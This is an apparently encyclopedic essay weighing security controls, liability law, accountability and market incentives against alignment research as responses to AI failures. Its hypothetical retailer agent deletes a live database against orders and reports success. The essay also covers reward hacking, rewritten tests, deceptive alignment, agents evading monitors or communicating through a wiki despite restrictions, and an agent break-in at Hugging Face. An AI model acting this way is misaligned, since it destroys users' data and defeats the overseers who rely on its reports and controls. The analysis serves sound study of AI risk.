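# Treating AI failures with security, liability, accountability and market incentives rather than as alignment problems

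## What counts as an alignment problem, and what the conventional tools are

Alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend. When an AI system causes harm, people disagree about what kind of failure it was. Some engineers, lawyers and policy scholars hold that many AI harms have ordinary causes, such as weak security and careless testing, and that security engineering, legal liability, accountability and market incentives are the better response (the conventional-tools view). Others hold that important failures come from what training has led models to pursue, so outside controls alone will not fix them (the alignment view).

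A hypothetical case shows how the two views can agree on the facts and still disagree. Suppose a retailer maintains its software with an AI agent, a model that works over many steps using tools, for example to run code or send requests. An employee tells the agent to fix a fault that stops new orders from saving, and not to touch live customer data. The agent traces the fault to a mismatch between the program and the layout of the database. After several repairs fail, it deletes the live database, builds an empty one with the right layout, and runs the tests. The tests pass, and the agent reports that the job is done.

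Someone who holds the alignment view would say that the agent put finishing the task ahead of following its instructions. Training had probably rewarded it many times for finishing tasks, and the habit carried over to a case where finishing was not what the employee most wanted, so they would change the training. A security engineer would point out that the agent had a credential that let it delete the live database, although the repair needed only a copy, and that nobody had to approve the deletion. A careless contractor with the same credential could have done the same damage, so the engineer would withdraw the credential and require approval for deletions.

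Both descriptions are true of the case, and either remedy might have saved the data that afternoon, but each leaves a different risk. An agent that is retrained but keeps broad access can still make an honest mistake, while one that is restricted but not retrained may look for another way to make the test pass. Real agents have also destroyed databases, though those cases are usually less clear-cut.

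The passing test is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Developers cannot directly measure what they want, so they train models against a stand-in, such as a test suite or human ratings. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments in which optimising harder for a stand-in first improved performance on the real goal and then reduced it.

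### Two meanings of misalignment

In the narrow sense, misalignment means that a model competently pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gave an influential version of this definition, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges is aligned in this sense. Christiano set aside errors of knowledge and ability because he thought them less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He also set aside measures such as locking an AI in a secure box, because they help people cope with a difference in aims without preventing it.

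Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call a harm misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that harm would follow. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. They recommend standard safety engineering for mistakes and expect it to work about as well as it does for human error.

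On either definition, whether the retailer's agent was misaligned depends on a fact missing from the story. If the agent took the live database for a test copy, it made a mistake. If its log shows that it identified the database as live, noted the instruction and deleted the data anyway, it was misaligned. Few logs will be that clear. Christiano conceded that it is uncertain how words like "intention" apply to an AI system at all, and Shah and colleagues use "knowing" broadly enough to include a learned instinctive bias.

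Broad definitions of misalignment don't depend on what the system was trying to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity towards behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. One of its examples is an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, which counts because nobody intended the output. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) falls between the narrow and broad definitions. It refers to goals that deviate from what humans intended, and keeps a separate category of "pure malfunction" for failures such as the odd strings of text that made the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 respond erratically. Nobody intended those responses either, so the broader definition seems to cover them.

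*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces much of the confusion about alignment to three research goals that share the name: getting models to perform tasks reliably, keeping their effects on society good, and preventing AI systems from taking over. A researcher who cares about reliability can call a model misaligned whenever its output is not the best possible in every respect, which makes every bug an alignment failure. The goals can also conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements improves its reliability, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that this training makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

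In the blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Ozy Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be incapable, unable to aim or interpret its camera, or it may be misaligned. In the misaligned case, all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not, so it learned to shoot people in hats, and the child was wearing one. Brennan also classes several familiar faults as misalignment. Models invent facts because training rewarded guessing but not saying "I don't know". They flatter because human raters preferred agreement. Coding agents delete files or rewrite tests so that they pass, because training rewarded passing tests.

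A reader commenting on the post asked why, on this usage, every deviation from ideal behaviour, including ordinary buggy code, would not count as an alignment issue. The reader thought the concept had been worth studying because it named a new kind of risk, a machine that behaves as if it were actively hostile, and that most of Brennan's examples did not fit. A defender of the conventional-tools view could go further and argue that if a company chooses a training method that rewards confident guessing because customers like confident answers, the model is behaving roughly as the company trained it to, and the fault is a business decision.

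Each side's definition of misalignment partly determines how common it appears, before anyone examines a model. On Brennan's usage, the retailer's agent is very likely misaligned, and the claim that "misalignment is already common" follows almost immediately. On the reader's usage, the deletion is a bug unless there is evidence of something like hostility, and misalignment is rare. Arguments about catastrophe have the same problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that, on the usual definitions, some misalignment in artificial agents would be unsurprising, but points out that an argument for human disempowerment needs misalignment in a much stronger sense. Evidence of flattery and deleted files does not establish misalignment in that stronger sense.

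Brennan claims that the two kinds of fault respond differently as models improve, and this claim doesn't depend on what the faults are called. Better aim fixes the incapable drone but makes the hat-shooting drone deadlier. Experiments can provide evidence for or against this prediction.

People who hold the alignment view also find it hard to say which failures are alignment problems. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that oversell their work, hide gaps and cheat on hard tasks. It is based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have since been superseded. The author calls the agents' behaviour misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense" and doubts that coherent bad goals cause it. For many of the examples, the author says it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is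 capability.

Großmann offers a partial solution. If people infer misalignment from a bad outcome, they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and "misalignment" becomes a catch-all for failure. He draws a comparison with negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care and judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Investigators should likewise judge a model against intentions that somebody set beforehand. The retailer's case passes this test because the employee told the agent to leave live data alone. If the employee had only assumed that no one would delete a database, the charge of misalignment would rest on an intention reconstructed afterwards.

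### What the conventional tools act on

Security controls limit what a system can do. The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the task needs. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. Approval steps require a human decision before an irreversible action. These controls also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a conference with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. Its companion report lists least privilege and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. At the retailer, a credential that could read the live database but not alter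 it would have blocked the deletion, whatever the agent's goal was.

Liability makes whoever could have prevented a harm pay for it, so that preventing harm costs less than being careless. *The Alignment Mistake* (Slee, 2025) illustrates the two main forms, negligence and strict liability. A driver who crashes after doing nothing wrong is not negligent, while a maker of explosives is strictly liable for the outcome however careful the work. If the retailer's customers could recover their losses from the retailer, or the retailer from the agent's developer, whoever had to pay would have a reason to check credentials before the next repair.

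Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for a failure, whether or not they also have to pay. Its tools include logs of who authorised what, duties to report incidents, and root-cause investigations, which cover the organisational and training causes of a failure as well as the immediate one. An investigator at the retailer would want to know who issued the credential and whether the developer had seen similar deletions in testing.

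Market incentives affect a company's sales and costs. Customers can leave a supplier whose agents destroy data, and insurers can charge it more. This pressure depends on whether buyers can tell which products are safer. The Redwood Research post predicts that companies will fairly quickly fix the faults users notice, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix those that are hard to measure.

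Of these tools, only security controls act directly on the agent. The rest change what people do, which may include retraining the model. A developer facing a large damages claim, for example, might well spend money on alignment research. The two views' remedies are therefore compatible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on both. It describes many recent incidents as preventable with existing methods and calls for stronger incentives and accountability, but also sets priorities for alignment research.

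### Three claims that often travel together

Writers who favor the conventional tools tend to make three claims together: that the causes of AI failures are ordinary, that ordinary remedies work whatever the cause, and that the word "misalignment" shifts blame from companies to machines. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Law professor Kate Klonick makes the claim about causes most plainly in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). Writing about the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, she concluded that the evidence showed "ordinary firms that cut corners". Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also reject the idea of a rogue machine, but they argue that the incidents mark the limits of AI's generality, because the models could not step back and question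 a plan that had become absurd. If they are right, the cause is a peculiarity of the technology, and Klonick's diagnosis is at best incomplete.

Repeated trials are one way to test the claim about causes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which changes between attempts. For a numerical answer, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Failures that are mostly bias look like misalignment, while those that are mostly variance look like industrial accidents. The retailer could run its agent a hundred times on a copy of the system. Ninety-five deletions would suggest a learned preference for the shortcut, whereas three deletions among various other errors would suggest an accident.

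Bias alone does not prove misalignment, though. If a misleading label made the live database look like a test copy, even an aligned model might make the same mistake in every run, so the retailer would have to correct the label and run the trials again. Staged tests show that a cause exists, but they give little evidence of how often it operates in daily use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that models in such tests can go beyond ordinary errors to strategic and deceptive acts, but stresses that researchers built the situations to provoke them.

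The claim about remedies does not depend on the claim about causes, and some of the best support for it comes from people who take misalignment seriously. Shah and colleagues plan to try to train an aligned model, but also to assume that training has failed and treat the model as an untrusted insider, subject to monitoring and access control. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) likewise argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can be functionally indistinguishable from a disloyal employee, but adds that agencies have not yet adapted their insider-risk programmes to AI.

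To test this claim, researchers have to put a model that does misbehave behind the controls, since success with a well-behaved model proves little. They then have to count how often harm still gets through and repeat the test with stronger models. In the retailer's case, the informative trial is the one where the agent finds that its credential cannot delete anything, and either stops and reports the obstacle or searches the company's files for a credential that can. On the alignment view, this search should become more common, or more successful, as capability grows. Shah and colleagues argue that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities pull ahead of its supervisor's, which is a reason to take this prediction seriously. A control that holds against today's agents could therefore support the claim for those agents but leave it open for later models.

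Gravestein (2026) argues in *The Great Misalignment* that the word "misalignment" shifts responsibility from the maker to the technology. When a toaster catches fire, he writes, we call it a faulty product and do not say that it is out of line with human values. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, makes the same complaint about press language and quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" for the way designers, deployers and customers can blame one another. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli cites an Associated Press warning to journalists that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand.

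The complaint's logic is weaker than its popularity suggests. Misalignment in the narrow sense comes from training, and the company did the training. Gravestein calls misalignment another word for faulty design, and a manufacturer is still responsible for a defect that has a technical name. He also allows that OpenAI may have been grossly negligent and that its models may also be getting harder to contain.

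These writers give examples of language but don't measure whether the word shifts blame in practice. Useful evidence would include experiments in which people assign fault after reading about the same incident in different words, and records of how courts and regulators respond when a company says that its model acted on its own. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has already described human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His comparison fits an agent that follows its orders, but the retailer's agent had orders to leave the data alone, so a court would have to look for fault elsewhere, in the credential, the missing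 approval step or the training.

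## Arguments from safety engineering, and the replies

A safety engineer investigating the retailer's lost database would see a single system that includes the credential, the missing approval step, the model's training and the manager who let an agent repair live software.

Much of this approach comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep its parts safe, and that the system includes managers, regulators and working habits as well as machines. Such a system can fail even when every part meets its specification. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander probe, probably because the software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and cut the engines. The sensor had detected a real jolt, and the software followed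 its written requirements, which did not mention such jolts.

Leveson's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from the losses to prevent. The analyst diagrams which people and systems instruct which others, and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or stopped too soon. The analyst then looks for why someone might make that error, and often finds a false belief about what the people or systems being instructed are doing. At the retailer, a manager may have issued a standing credential because she thought agents made their repairs on a copy, and no report reached her to show otherwise. Sending her that report would reduce the risk whether the agent deleted the data by mistake or deliberately.

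*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's method to AI. Her framework suits the subject because it already describes safety problems as a loss of control somewhere in a structure of people and machines. In writing about AI, "loss of control" usually has a narrower meaning, suggesting a machine escaping human command. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum essay named after Leveson's book, treats loss of control as a process that unfolds over time and can reinforce itself. It advises engineers to "think up the chain", starting with a deployed system and its monitoring.

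The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes fail badly even when competent people run them well. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these failures normal accidents because they are inherent in the system's design. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. He recommended giving up nuclear power.

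The two theories recommend different remedies for AI. A follower of Leveson would look for the missing constraint and add it. If hundreds of agents shared tools and credentials at machine speed, a follower of Perrow would want smaller groups, slower hand-offs and work that people can undo, and might conclude that some deployments should not exist. Neither theory depends on what the agents are trying to do, which appeals to people who hold the conventional-tools view but is also what their critics object to.

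### From products that don't work to safety outside the model

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that public debate tends to assume AI systems work and then asks whether their use is ethical, while many harms come from systems that don't do their job. They sorted these failures into impossible tasks, engineering errors, breakdowns after release and false claims about what a product can do.

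In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that lures someone into opening a malicious link. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, because the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to help with phishing would therefore have to refuse to write emails. They concluded that defences belong at the receiving end, in email scanners and lists of malicious sites.

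This argument concerns misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to apply less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The retailer's case suggests why. If the agent recognised the database as live, the employee's instruction gave it all the context it needed, and an argument from missing context does not apply. People who hold the alignment view worry most about that possibility. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe rejects any blanket rule. He argues that some measures work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes judgement.

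*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream work means assessing a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Upstream work means examining a general model before anyone has settled on a use, for example to find out whether it could evade human control. Downstream methods need a boundary around the system, which a general-purpose agent that can write its own tools does not have.

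The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* compares a model to a bank teller who follows every rule and still helps a fraudster, because no single transaction reveals the scheme. Banks catch this kind of fraud with limits, audits and alarms that do not depend on the teller. The essay also warns that training models to behave can do harm by creating false confidence. For example, a developer who sees a chatbot refuse to write malicious code may skip the security controls. This is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence of how often it happens.

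### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor worked these ideas into a general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human direction. They intend the phrase to describe present AI, forecast its future and recommend how people should treat it.

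The forecast depends on a distinction between inventing a method and using it. A new method can arrive suddenly, but people then have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Figures from August 2024, now more than two years old, show that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

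Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Moving faster can be dangerous. The hospital software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting treatment that had already begun.

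Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They describe the feared disaster as a sequence in which capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can keep a capable enough system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting the power people give these systems.

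They do not want a person to approve every action, because reviewers end up approving everything without scrutiny, or firms that require review lose out to competitors that skip it. Most of their controls let the agent act on its own but limit or monitor what it does. Examples are audits before release, monitoring that calls in a person when behaviour changes, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, least privilege, and designs that make actions reversible. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

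For accidents, they put the main responsibility on developers and deployers, expect market pressure to provide much of the incentive for safety, and want regulation where that pressure falls short. They cite self-driving cars as a success. Waymo, which had the best safety record, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Market pressure worked less well on social media. People can trace a crash to a car, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation feeds do to users, so companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety. A deleted database is as easy to trace as a crash, but the harm from a chatbot whose flattery slowly distorts someone's judgement seems harder to establish, like the effects of a feed.

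On misuse, they extend the phishing argument. A model could judge its users better with access to more information about them, such as their search history, but that access would violate least privilege and expose private data to theft.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course or not, and better measurements settled the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet. A critic could reply that AI risk resembles nuclear war in this respect, since the outcome depends on many future choices by companies, attackers and users.

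In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would happen, mainly because of the way organisations adopt technology. If a robot sent to buy paperclips broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it a factory. A model might instead behave well until it had gained power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. They acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deceit, and fall back on defences outside the model.

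Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be sure that their forecast is right, so they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because a flaw in one dominant model would expose every product built on it. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better cyber defences would help no matter who is right about superintelligence. Promoting open models is a harder choice because it gives more defenders good tools but would make a dangerous system harder to contain. They favour it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. They are lukewarm about liability. They think it suits AI better than trying to predict harm in advance, but the cause of a harm is often uncertain, and liability may discourage development.

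### What the argument assumes

The reply to the paperclip scenario works only if organisations give AI systems responsibility step by step, and if good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. The second condition might not hold for a deceptive system, which could behave well only during its trial period. Military competition could shorten that period, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

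The argument for human control also relies on a claim about ability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, except at a few tasks, such as chess, where human limitations like speed are decisive. Mathematics is a difficult case for this view, because AI systems have now solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and the mathematicians had not been held back by slow calculation. The comparison can also become meaningless, since any gain in AI ability counts as a gain for the person using it. Control depends instead on whether that person can still tell when the AI is wrong.

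Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse does not depend on slow adoption, though readers often assume it does. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal at all in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepted their economic argument but thought that abilities that surprise even developers could justify government limits on what companies release. They replied that attackers can do damage without first reorganising a company, so the risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

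They cited automated tools that search software for flaws as a precedent. Although these tools have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, they came to be used mainly for defence. Restricting AI models, they argued, would help for a few months at most, until open models caught up. They also conceded that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US federal government has done little to build resilience. Their preferred defence therefore depends on resilience work that governments have mostly failed to do so far.

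### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised after July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face challenged the view that the risks come mainly from deployment. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents involved, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Two months later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could advance in a single field such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how uneven its progress is.

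They still prefer outside controls. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that further spending on control will probably achieve more than further spending on alignment. But they disagree with security practitioners who think companies only need to apply thirty-year-old methods. They think controls will keep up with more capable agents only if companies pay for research, turn the results into usable tools and reorganise so that staff adopt them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

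*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor offered a middle ground between security practitioners and AI safety researchers. The shift is smaller than it sounds, since people can agree on the next set of controls without agreeing about superintelligence. The admission about companies matters more, because it weakens the case for relying on market pressure and strengthens the case for liability and regulation. It does not show that alignment research would have done better.

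### If AI improves faster than institutions

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the timetable. It forecasts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to do things the normal-technology argument assumes AI cannot do.

Narayanan and Kapoor had addressed this possibility in the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They wrote that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and that they expected AI's share of the work to grow gradually. Even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, products and institutions would still take time to change. This is a good reply to concerns about jobs and economic growth, but a weaker one to concerns about loss of control, because an agent in a laboratory can act before anyone adopts it, as they later recognised.

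Evidence about current systems does not decide the matter either. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay of theirs that presents early evidence, from two case studies, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. That finding is compatible with a forecast that runs for up to ten years. History is also inconclusive. People have often wrongly predicted that a technology would break with the past, which is a reason to be suspicious of such predictions, but the same reasoning would have led people to dismiss the breaks that did occur.

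### A component that looks for a way round

Much of safety engineering deals with parts that wear out, jam or receive bad information. An agent, by contrast, may try something else when it meets an obstacle, and the risk that it gets through grows with each attempt. If a control fails on one attempt in a thousand, an agent that makes a thousand independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

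Security engineers, however, have always planned for opponents who search for weaknesses, and they add alarms. Suppose monitoring catches one in ten failed attempts, and the company stops the agent the first time it is caught. The agent's chance of getting through falls to about 1 per cent, no matter how long it is prepared to keep trying. Even a poor alarm helps a great deal, as long as somebody acts on it and the agent does not learn to avoid it.

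People who hold the alignment view doubt the last condition. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make alignment harder and incidents more damaging. The alarm would then miss more failed attempts as the agent improved. If it caught only one in a thousand, the agent's chance of getting through would rise to about one half.

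Agents can also find connections that nobody meant to give them. The Collective Intelligence Project essay argues that an AI can affect the world only through the connections people grant it, so those connections are the best place for controls. But such controls depend on engineers knowing what the agent can reach, and people can grant more access than they realise. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate during evaluations, despite restrictions on doing so.

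Archer and Suhendra argue that general intelligence includes the ability to question an absurd plan. If they are right, a system clever enough to defeat good controls would also be sensible enough to question a ruinous plan, which is another reason for calm. This may hold when a system misunderstands what its employer wants, but it does not cover an agent that understands its employer would object and carries on anyway, as human employees sometimes do.

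### Failures that allow no second attempt

Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their aircraft. People can learn this way only from failures that leave someone alive to study them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position that AI more capable than people in every field would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with present methods is human extinction. If that is right, the controls on such a system have to work the first time.

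They also expect AI to pass quickly through the human level, where people might still learn from its mistakes. Within about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect warnings to come before serious harm. They point out that the misbehaviour of agents in 2026 became widely known while the agents were still far from causing such harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was fairly small. These incidents show that some warnings arrive early, but they cannot show that all will, because an agent that hid its traces well would be missing from the record. An early warning also helps only if the fix it prompts still works on a more capable system.

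### Whether layers of defence fail together

Engineers who must prevent a disaster rather than learn from one usually stack several protections, in the hope that one will hold when another fails. A common picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) work through an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, so they protect no better than one technique would.

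Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, including sudden jumps in capability, deception that emerges early in training, and collusion between AI systems. The cheapest techniques share most of their weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two related methods, one that replaces the human ratings with AI feedback and one that trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion.

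Other combinations look better in theory, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue before a human judge, which may expose deception. Representation engineering directly alters a model's internal activity, and it works under several conditions that would make debate fail. Six of the seven techniques, including these two, still depend on models generalizing correctly from training to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would probably perform much worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

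These ratings are judgements and are not fully consistent, so the broad pattern is more credible than any single entry. For example, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in their table, but suggest in their text that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai did not include monitoring and other outside controls in their comparison, but called them promising additions because they differ so much from training methods. This is a good argument for combining the two views' remedies.

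Outside controls can share weaknesses too. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of some condition that defeats every layer, and that otherwise each layer fails independently one time in ten. With *n* layers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ, which is about 1.1 per cent for three layers and 1.0 per cent for ten. The seven extra layers barely lower the risk, and a large improvement requires making the shared condition rarer.

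An agent skilled enough to chain together flaws in every layer would be a shared condition of this kind. Managers in a hurry would be another, because they can postpone the sandbox, the monitoring and the alignment research at the same time. Leveson counted managers as part of the system for this sort of reason, and adding more technical layers does not remove the problem.

Arguments like these can show which quantities matter, but estimating them requires experiments that test how well the controls hold and records of real failures that show how often companies leave out protections they know about. Until that evidence exists, Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that more money for control will do more good than more money for alignment remains a judgement about two research programmes whose rates of progress nobody has compared.

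## Economic and legal theory of liability for AI harm

Liability deters carelessness by making it cost more than prevention. How well it works depends on what the victim has to prove and on whether the company can afford to pay.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Most precautions reduce P without eliminating it, so B should be compared with the expected harm that the precaution prevents.

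Suppose an AI developer could spend $2 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Expected harm would fall by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million. That reduction is twice the cost of the tests, so omitting them is negligent. If a second $2 million round of tests only cut the chance from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, it would prevent $0.5 million of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

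If a developer ran the first round of tests but not the second and the harm happened anyway, it would owe damages under strict liability but not under negligence. It would still run the same tests under either rule. Under strict liability, its expected total cost for tests and damages is $5 million with no tests, $3 million with one round and $4.5 million with two, so it would stop after one.

The liability rule can determine whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the release would earn it $2.5 million before any spending on tests or damages. Under negligence, the developer spends $2 million on tests and releases the model for a profit of $0.5 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it does not release the model because it would lose $0.5 million. That is the better result if nobody else benefits from the release. But if users and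 other people would gain more than $0.5 million beyond what they pay, strict liability has kept a worthwhile product off the market. Much of the disagreement about AI liability is about which of these cases is more common.

### What the victim has to prove

Lawyers have proposed four main forms of liability for AI developers.

| Form of liability | What the victim must prove | Effect on care | Effect on the amount of risky activity |
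|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and broke it, and the breach caused the harm | Strong where courts can tell which precautions were reasonable | Weak, because a careful developer does not pay for the harm that remains |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | Strong even where courts cannot judge precautions | Strong, and possibly excessive where other people share the benefits |
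| Product liability | A defect in something the developer sold or distributed caused the harm | Strong for a product's design, weaker for testing and staff monitoring | Varies with the test for a defect |
| Vicarious liability | The AI, while working for the company, did something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it | Strong for the model's conduct, weaker for controls outside it | Fairly strong, because even a careful company pays for such acts |

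In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan compares these rules in detail and favours negligence, partly because the last two leave gaps. Product liability covers only things that someone sells or distributes, so it would not apply when a thief steals a badly guarded model, or when an agent escapes from a company's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

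Product liability also directs a jury's attention to the design of the finished product. But developers find a model's internal numbers through an automated search rather than designing them, and the complaint may be that the company tested the result too little. If staff who review suspicious accounts overlook someone planning a cyberattack, there may be nothing wrong with the model.

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Applied to AI, it can fail to hold a careless company liable when the model itself behaved sensibly. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model relies on a faulty database supplied by its developer and tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The developer was careless to supply the database, even though the model may have been right to rely on it.

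Vicarious liability could also distort the choice between training a model and controlling it from outside. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose model has a dangerous hacking skill. The developer could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or let only people with verified identities use the skill. The identity check may prevent more harm, but a model that helps a verified customer despite suspicious signs looks negligent, and the developer would then have to pay. The rule therefore favours training, even where people who hold the conventional-tools view would rightly prefer the identity check.

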